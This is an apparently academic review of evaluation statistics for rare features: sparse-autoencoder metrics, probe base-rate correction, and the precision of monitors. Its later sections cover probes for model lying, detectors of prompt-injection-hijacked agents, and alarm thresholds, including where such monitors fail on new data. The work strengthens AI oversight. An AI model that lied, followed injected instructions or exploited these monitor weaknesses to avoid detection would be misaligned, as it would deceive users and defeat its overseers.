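The plain mean can also mislead when dictionaries differ in size. Suppose a wider dictionary keeps the 900 common latents at 0.9 and has 3,100 rare ones that score 0.4. The rare latents score higher than before and the common ones are unchanged, yet the mean drops from 0.84 to 0.51 because most latents are now rare.

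### Why reconstruction error behaves like the weighted mean

Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between a network's activations and the autoencoder's version of them. Let $p_i$ be the base rate of feature $i$, $c_i^2$ its average squared strength when present, and $m_i$ the share of that squared strength that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If the features' directions barely overlap, the error is roughly:

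$$\text{error} \approx \sum_i p_i\,c_i^2\,m_i$$

In an averaged score, each feature's failure counts in proportion to how often the feature occurs. In SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, nominal base rates range from 40% down to 0.05%, and average strengths range from 5 to 4. Leaving out the most frequent feature would add roughly a thousand times as much error as leaving out the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that very frequent features dominate this error, while very rare ones are hard to learn.

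Both effects occur because autoencoders learn by reducing reconstruction error. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that the average correction to a latent's direction is proportional to its feature's frequency. In a simplified setting with plain gradient descent, the ratio of the slowest to the fastest learning time within a dictionary is at least the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to the rarest's. At SynthSAEBench's nominal rates, the slowest part would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser that many researchers use, narrows this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

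The formula also squares a feature's strength, so a rare feature counts for even less if it is weak. Delisle and Tan found that accurately reconstructing a single dominant direction can hide substantial error in the rest of the activation.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most features. In Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data, while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations. Such a gap may have causes other than rarity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left over. These had the best reconstruction of five designs but poor F1 scores. When the features' directions overlapped more, the autoencoders explained more variance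 but their F1 fell, so they seem to have been fitting the overlap instead of the features.

### An average over latents is not an average over features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench. That is fewer latents than the benchmark has features, which they chose because autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best design's latents had an average F1 score of about 0.88 for their best-matching features.

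The average of 0.88 covers only the latents a researcher has. It leaves out at least three quarters of the features, because they have no latent of their own. If every latent matched a different feature and each unmatched feature counted as zero, the average over all features would be 0.22, which reflects how much of the model the latents cover.

The same paper compares the latents with probes trained on labels, which reached a mean F1 of 0.974. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the probes only on the 4,096 most frequent features, and the score would probably be lower on the rarer ones. For example, a probe with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.98 on a feature with a base rate of 1% has a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on a feature with a base rate of 0.05%, its precision would be 0.71 and its F1 0.82.

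The two averages also cover different features, because a latent's best match can be any of the 16,384. The probes' advantage is probably real, since they learn from labels and autoencoders don't, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. Scoring the rarer features seems feasible, because the 2 million samples used for the probes should include about 1,000 positives for even the rarest.

Vafaii and colleagues use the same benchmark with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. They report a separate "Rare F1", the average over the least frequent quarter of the true features. Their training method, which compensates for rarity, beat the other designs on both this score and the overall average. Without the separate score, a reader couldn't tell whether the gain extended to rare features.

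### Latents that miss text like their own examples

No list of true features exists for real language models, so recall is harder to measure. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu instead measure sensitivity, which is the chance that a latent fires on new text similar to the text it already fires on. Sensitivity is like recall, except that the latent's own examples define the feature.

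For each latent, they collected 15 short extracts on which it fires, 10 with top activations and 5 sampled with a bias towards strong activations. They marked the firing tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which the latent fires. In early trials, adding a description of the latent made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

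They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Chance can't explain many of these, because a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would score 0.5 or less on ten independent texts only about once in 600 tries, or about twice among 1,347 latents.

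Poorly written test texts could also explain low scores, so the researchers checked some by hand without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the texts.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Wider dictionaries may contain more rare latents, so Tian, Tian and Hu also reweighted the latents to give every dictionary the same distribution of firing frequencies. Average sensitivity still fell, so unlike the drop in the constructed example above, this one was not due only to a change in the mix of rare and common latents.

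Within the million-latent dictionary, sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06). But the researchers calculated this after removing the rarest latents, and a narrower range of frequencies can weaken a correlation. Rare latents can still be good. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs) that fired on 159 of 500,000 samples. Its explanation had a detection F1 of 0.97, among the highest in the study.

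### What the filters removed

Tian, Tian and Hu kept only latents that passed two filters. First, a latent had to have at least 15 firing examples in 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would have about two, so this filter would exclude it. Second, a latent had to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers shortened them to the firing token and ten tokens on either side. Without the second filter, a latent that needs a longer context would look insensitive on any short text.

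The paper reports that filtering removed an average of 35% of latents from dictionaries of 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In the larger collection, the share removed rose from 51% with 65,000 latents to 79% with a million. The shortened-text filter seems to have removed most of the latents that were filtered out. In the widest dictionaries, an average of 2,278 latents reached that filter and 485 passed it.

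The average for the widest dictionaries therefore covers about a fifth of their latents. The table shows what the mean over all latents would be under different assumptions about the removed ones, using the midpoint of each reported range.

| | 65,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share removed | 51% | 79% |
| Mean sensitivity of the rest | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Mean if removed latents scored 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
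| Mean if removed latents scored 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mean if removed latents scored 0 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

If the removed latents scored 0.5 at both widths, the reported fall with width would roughly double. These latents may well have been less sensitive, since they often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. But a latent that depends on a whole paragraph could still be highly sensitive on longer text. The researchers found the same trend at every cut-off they tried for the shortened-text filter, so its direction looks sound for latents that work on short text.

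Reweighting by frequency can give more weight to rare latents that passed the filters, but it can't restore those the filters removed. Tian, Tian and Hu acknowledge that their evaluation is biased towards common latents and may miss important rare ones.

### Better reconstruction with less reliable latents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, split sensitivity by frequency. They used TopK autoencoders, in which only the $k$ highest-scoring latents can be active on an input, and called $k$ the active budget. They measured sensitivity as the chance that a latent active on a short text was still active on GPT-4o's paraphrase of it.

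They trained dictionaries of three widths on GPT-2 with three values of $k$, repeating each combination three times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the dictionaries' rare latents.

| What varies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by 15 percentage points, while dictionary width made little difference. In the widest dictionaries, the same increase in $k$ reduced reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose $k$ by reconstruction error alone would therefore have chosen the value at which rare latents were least sensitive.

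The proposed explanation is that rare latents often only just make it into the top $k$, so when a paraphrase changes the scores slightly, another latent takes their place. Of the active latents closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

The paper's figures don't fully support its description of the sensitivity loss as selective to rare latents. When width and $k$ increased together, average sensitivity fell about as much for medium latents (from 0.683 to 0.617) as for rare ones (from 0.650 to 0.585). It fell less for common latents, from 0.998 to 0.956.

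Tian, Tian and Hu also use "rare" in an unusual sense, for latents that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Even the rarest of these would fire about 10,000 times in their 2 million tokens. In the widest dictionary, 11,892 latents fired at least once, but only 3,134 fired often enough to fall into one of the three bands. The other 74% were too rare to score, so the study doesn't show what happens to most rare latents.

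The two studies appear to disagree about what lowers sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu found that it fell with width and rose when more latents were active at once, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that sensitivity fell as $k$ grew. Differences between the tests could explain this. One used new texts on the same theme and the other used paraphrases, and they covered latents of very different frequencies. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before running the autoencoder, so their results may not apply to individual tokens.

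They then trained autoencoders to keep active latents above their competitors on paraphrases. On texts not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error (0.880 to 0.888) and the share of latents that ever fired (96.70% to 96.66%) hardly changed, so the two sets of autoencoders would have looked equivalent on the usual averages.

However, sensitivity, like recall, can rise just because a latent fires on more of everything. In a separate check, the new training raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the right paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap between the two grew by only about one percentage point, so most of the improvement may come from latents that fire more readily on any text.

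### Reporting scores so that rare latents stay visible

The simplest remedy is to report scores by frequency band, with the limits of each band and the number of latents in it. The limits matter because one paper's rare latent can fire hundreds of times as often as another's. Estimating frequencies on separate text, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues did, is also better. Otherwise, a latent that happened to fire unusually often in the test text could land in the wrong band and affect that band's score.

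When latents are grouped into bands by how often they fire, a band's score can change because different latents have moved into it. For example, if a wider dictionary splits one common latent into ten specialised ones, all ten may move into a rarer band, even though the text and the underlying feature are the same. Bands based on the true feature's frequency avoid this problem, so it helps to use them as well where labels exist.

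Each band also needs a count of the excluded latents and the reason for excluding them. Suppose that 80 of the 100 rare latents in the constructed dictionary fire too rarely to be scored, and scores range from 0 to 1. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible means for the whole band.

| Band | Latents | Excluded for too few firings | Mean of those scored | Possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
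| Common | 900 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rare | 100 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.06–0.86 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.90 |

The overall mean looks well established, but almost nothing is known about the rare band.

A low percentile can reveal a minority of low-scoring latents even if nobody has recorded the latents' frequencies. With all 1,000 latents scored, the median is 0.9 and the 5th percentile is 0.3. But the chosen percentile has to be smaller than the low-scoring group's share of the latents. If only 2% of latents scored 0.3, the 5th percentile would be 0.9.

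Low quantiles are also sensitive to noise. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and researchers tested each on ten texts, about 7% would score 0.7 or less by chance, and the 5th percentile would be 0.7. Researchers can reduce this effect by testing each latent on more texts, or by retesting the lowest scorers on new texts, where a latent that scored badly by chance should score higher.

None of these summaries helps with latents that hardly ever fire in the test corpus. For those, the researcher needs a corpus where the rare feature is more common. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens, finding 15 examples takes about 15 million tokens of ordinary text, but only about 15,000 tokens from documents where the feature is a thousand times as common.

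Measuring reconstruction on enriched text also makes a missing feature easier to notice. In SynthSAEBench, an autoencoder that ignored the rarest feature would add an error of only about 0.001% of the activations' average squared length over all inputs, but about 2% on the inputs that contain the feature.

As with any positives used to measure recall, the researcher should find the enriched text by searching for the feature, not for places where the latent fires. Any precision or overall average calculated from that text also needs inverse-probability weights.

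## How should a probe for a rare behaviour be trained and judged?

Enriched text also helps researchers train probes for behaviours that a language model rarely shows, such as lying to its user. These probes usually combine many activations, so the choice of training data can change what they respond to. The training set can have a different base rate from the test set, and should have whichever rate makes the best use of a few positives. The test scores must reflect how well the probe works on the text where it will run, in which the behaviour may be far rarer.

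### Correcting the intercept

A logistic-regression probe multiplies the activations $\mathbf{a}$ by weights $\mathbf{w}$ and adds a constant $b$, called the intercept:

$$\text{logit} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$$

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds that the input is positive, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%.

Suppose a researcher keeps every positive but keeps each negative only with probability $s$. Among inputs with similar activations, the odds of a positive are then $1/s$ times as high as in the corpus. Adding $\log s$ to the trained logit reverses this:

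$$\text{logit}_{\text{corpus}} = \text{logit}_{\text{trained}} + \log s$$

In the constructed corpus, the researcher kept 3,000 of 999,000 negatives, so $\log s$ is about −5.8. If the trained probe gives a token a 50% probability of being in a paper title, the corrected probability is 0.3%. For the corrected probability to reach 50%, the probe must give the token a probability of 99.7%.

Political scientists have the same problem with wars, because most pairs of countries are at peace in most years. The course notes *Rare Events* describe two solutions from King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), which are to correct the intercept or to weight the observations. An appendix to *Stagewise Boosting Distributional Regression* (2024) shows algebraically that correcting the intercept adds a constant to the logit and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. Both solutions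 need the true share of positives. Researchers often don't know it, so the statistics package Zelig also accepts lower and upper bounds on it.

Class weights change the effective base rate without removing any data. Balanced weights set it to 50%. To convert the trained probe's probabilities to the corpus base rate, the researcher adds the log odds of that rate to the probe's logits. For a feature found in one token in a thousand, the log odds are −6.9.

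Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC and AUPRC on a given test set stay the same. But a rule such as "flag anything above 50%" will flag far fewer inputs. The correction also improves calibration, so inputs given a probability of 20% are positive closer to 20% of the time. Retraining the probe with different class weights can change the ranking, because it can change $\mathbf{w}$ as well as $b$, especially in a small dataset.

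The constant also doesn't fully correct the logits if the researcher samples some negatives more heavily than others. Suppose the training set includes 500 of the 1,100 section-title tokens and 3,000 of the other 997,900 negatives. The correction is then −0.8 logits for section titles and −5.8 for other text. Without it, the probe would score section titles about 5 logits too low relative to other text, so here the correction does affect the ranking.

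Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, make the correction during training by adding $-\log \pi(\mathbf{x})$ to the logit, where $\pi(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability of keeping a negative with features $\mathbf{x}$. Removing that term after training gives probabilities for the corpus. Weighting each kept negative by $1/\pi(\mathbf{x})$ also works, but a negative that was unlikely to be kept gets a large weight and can dominate the fit. Wang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their method never has higher variance than weighting. A researcher who mainly wants the probe to reject section titles might still leave the correction out, as long as nobody reads the probe's outputs as probabilities in the corpus.

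### How many negatives to train on

When positives are rare, they provide most of the information about a probe's weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, even if the researcher uses every negative. Discarding most negatives loses almost no information if the rest still greatly outnumber the positives, but keeping only as many negatives as positives does lose information.

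A simple probe shows how much. Suppose its direction is the difference between the average activations on $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, and both classes vary equally. The variance of that difference is proportional to:

$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}$$

With ten positives, the variance is proportional to 1/10 + 1/(number of negatives), which is 0.20 for ten negatives, 0.11 for a hundred and just over 0.10 for 1,750. Adding negatives beyond the first ten can therefore halve the variance at most, and a hundred negatives achieve most of that reduction.

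Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this on two tasks in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. In the first, probes on Gemma-2-9b identified spam in the Enron-Spam email collection, using training sets that had either 1,750 negatives or as many negatives as positives. In the second, probes on Llama-3.3-70B identified dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. The larger training set for this task had 340 negatives. They also tested the email probes on text-message spam, which was not in any probe's training data.

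The table gives the average change from using many negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
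| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gain in AUC almost disappears with 50 or more positives, probably because balanced training already works well by then. The gain in recall on MASK doesn't shrink, so AUC alone would understate the value of extra negatives there. On text messages, recall fell in both ranges. All the extra negatives were emails, so the probes may have learned more about ordinary email than about spam in general. More negatives from one source can't replace negatives from the setting where the probe will be used.

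The linear probes and the probes on SAE latents both used balanced class weights, so their gains came from extra information rather than from a change in the effective base rate. The researchers also removed emails that the model misclassified. This makes sense for testing whether a probe can find information the model represents, but it removes ordinary emails that the model classified as spam, which are probably among the hardest negatives.

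Copying the existing positives adds no information, since it has the same effect as giving them a higher class weight. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the real positives. Increasing them to ten or twenty times the original number made performance worse, particularly when there were very few real emails to start from. The researchers suspect that the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style.

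Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might also help when positives are scarce, since a probe could use a few meaningful latents instead of fitting thousands of activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 datasets, with 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95%. For each dataset and share, the researchers chose the method with the best validation AUC from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then chose again with SAE probes added to the set, and compared the two chosen methods on test data.

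Adding SAE probes gave no average improvement at any share of positive examples. They were selected on validation data more often when the classes were very unequal, but this didn't lead to better test scores. The result was the same on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

That is good evidence against SAE probes as a general remedy for imbalance, at least down to a base rate of 5%. Many behaviours are far rarer. The test sets also had the same share of positives as the training sets, and the only metric was AUC, so the experiment doesn't show how precise any of the probes would be in use.

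### Precision where the probe will run

Suppose a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On a balanced test set, 99% of the inputs it flags would be true positives. The table applies the earlier precision formula to 100,000 inputs at several base rates.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
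| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A probe with 8.3% precision may be acceptable if someone can read 12 flagged replies for every lie they find, but it would be useless if the system automatically blocked every flagged reply. Deciding whether a probe is good enough therefore requires knowing both the base rate and how the flags will be used.

Raising recall barely improves precision here. At a base rate of 0.1%, an increase in recall from 50% to 59%, about the size of the gain on Enron emails, would raise precision only from 4.8% to 5.6%. A probe with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is that low, a researcher would need about 3,300 negatives, even if none of them triggered a false alarm.

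### Detectors of hijacked agents

A prompt injection can hijack AI agents that act through tools such as email and payment services. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at 11 evaluations of systems that detect such hijacking or other anomalies. In each test set that contained both classes, between 16% and 86% of samples were positive, and no evaluation varied that share.

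They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. These detectors read records of the agent's tool calls instead of its activations, but the same arithmetic applies. One was a logistic regression on counts of each tool and summaries of the agent's behaviour. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the positives in the training data. On the test data, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192.

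At a base rate of 2%, those rates give a precision of 0.076. In 1,000 sessions, the detector would raise about 203 alarms, of which about 15 would be real. But that precision depends on the negatives in the test set, 27% of which were hard. The table shows how precision changes with the share of hard negatives, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Negatives | Share flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
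|---|---|---|
| Benign sessions only | 11.8% | 0.117 (0.097–0.145) |
| Test mix, 27% hard | 19.2% | 0.076 (0.067–0.088) |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 (0.034–0.047) |

The intervals in the three rows barely touch or don't overlap, so none of them covers the uncertainty about the mix. The 27% figure comes from the design of the test set, not from observing real agents. If only 1% of negatives in real use were hard, precision would be about 0.115. The researchers recommend reporting a false-positive rate for each class of negative, which would let readers do this calculation.

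Discarding positives to make a test set match a low base rate wastes the examples that are hardest to collect. An earlier version of the study did this until only 2% of the test set was positive, which made the interval for its measure of ranking quality at that base rate about 2.5 times as wide. The later version calculated precision from the recall and false-positive rate measured on the full test set.

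A modest difference in AUROC can also come with a large difference in precision. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 and, at the same base rate, a precision of 0.238, about three times the logistic regression's precision. Part of the difference in precision comes from the thresholds, since the network's recall was only 0.682.

A third detector, which used word frequencies from the full text of each session, seemed almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false positives among 825 negatives. That result still allows a false positive rate of up to 0.4%, so the detector's precision at a 2% base rate could be as low as 0.77. The larger problem is that each category of synthetic session had its own template. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the detector's AUROC was 0.520, close to chance, a drop that an interval calculated from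 the first benchmark could not have predicted.

Thresholds can fail on new data too. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the logistic regression at test time, its false-positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657 at the same threshold. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for using a language model to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked AgentDojo sessions well without training on them, with an AUROC of 0.930, but its own alarm rule had a precision of only 0.096 at a 2% base rate.

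When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the same prompt, precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo (interval 0.203 to 0.591) and 0.054 on AgentDrift. A claim about this monitor's precision therefore has to name the model that ran the prompt and the source of the sessions.

### Setting a threshold for a false-alarm budget

People who use probes often start from a false-alarm budget, the highest false-positive rate they will accept. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors this way on four tasks. Gao required the monitors to detect at least 80% of positives at budgets of both 5% and 10% before looking at their performance at the chosen thresholds.

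The first two rows below show results for monitors that combined activations with information from the text. The third shows results for a probe that used average activations to predict whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. Each cell in the last two columns gives the share of positives detected, followed by the false-positive rate on the test data.

| Behaviour to predict | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
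|---|---|---|---|
| Input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2%, 0.7% | 74.2%, 2.3% |
| Model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9%, 2.4% | 78.2%, 9.1% |
| Agent will follow an injection | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 10.5%, 0% |

All three monitors missed the 80% requirement at both budgets despite their high AUROCs. On the first task, strict thresholds probably explain part of the shortfall, since the monitor used less than a quarter of either budget and would have detected more positives with a looser threshold. The refusal result is harder to attribute to strict thresholds. A probe on activations alone still detected only about 75% of refusals with a looser threshold aimed at 5% false alarms.

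Even the second monitor, at the 5% budget, would raise mostly false alarms for a rare behaviour. With a recall of 71.9% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%, its precision would be 0.23 at a base rate of 1% and 0.03 at 0.1%.

The thresholds were cautious because they had to hold with 95% confidence on new data. The most cautious option is to set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent negatives, which gives 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below about $3/m$. Meeting a 10% budget this way takes at least 29 negatives, a 5% budget 59, a 1% budget 299 and a 0.1% budget 2,995. On the fourth task, which used web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent negatives for setting the threshold. No finite threshold could meet the 5% or 10% budget, so the monitor raised no alarms, even though the probe's AUROC on the task was 0.874. Reporting this as a false-positive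 rate of zero would be misleading.

Having enough negatives doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate on different data. For the injection task, Gao used 100 negatives to set thresholds, but two thresholds intended for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. The calculation assumes that the test negatives come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and here they apparently didn't. The detection rates measured on the test set are also rough, because it had only 38 positives, two fewer than Gao's minimum.

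These rates also depend on what counts as one input. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same agent task into one case and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the probe. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The AUROC of 0.922 compared individual attempts, which partly explains why the probe ranked well but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. A lie detector that checks every reply in a long conversation has the same problem.

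The probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse one for a given budget. Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao presents this only as an exploratory example, because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection much worse.

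### What to report

A report on a probe for a rare behaviour needs to state the assumed base rate, the sources and mix of the negatives, how the threshold was set, and how uncertain the results are. Suppose a lie-detecting probe's threshold is set on separate data. On the test set, the probe flags 180 of 200 lies, 2 of 2,000 ordinary replies and 50 of 500 hard negatives, such as replies in which the model plays a dishonest character.

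Pooling the negatives gives a false-positive rate of 2.1%, which would mean a precision of 0.04 at a base rate of 0.1%. The 2.1% depends on hard negatives making up one in five of the pool, which they do only because the researcher collected 500 of them. Reporting the two rates separately, 0.1% for ordinary replies and 10% for hard negatives, lets a reader calculate precision for other mixes of the two.

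| Base rate of lies | 1% of negatives are hard | 5% of negatives are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.13 |

If the researcher doesn't know the base rate or the mix, reporting the whole table is less misleading than reporting any one cell. Each cell also needs an interval. Two false alarms among 2,000 ordinary replies are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36%. With a base rate of 0.1% and 1% hard negatives, that uncertainty alone puts precision between 0.16 and 0.45. If many replies came from the same conversations, the interval should be wider, and the researcher should calculate it by resampling whole conversations instead of single replies.
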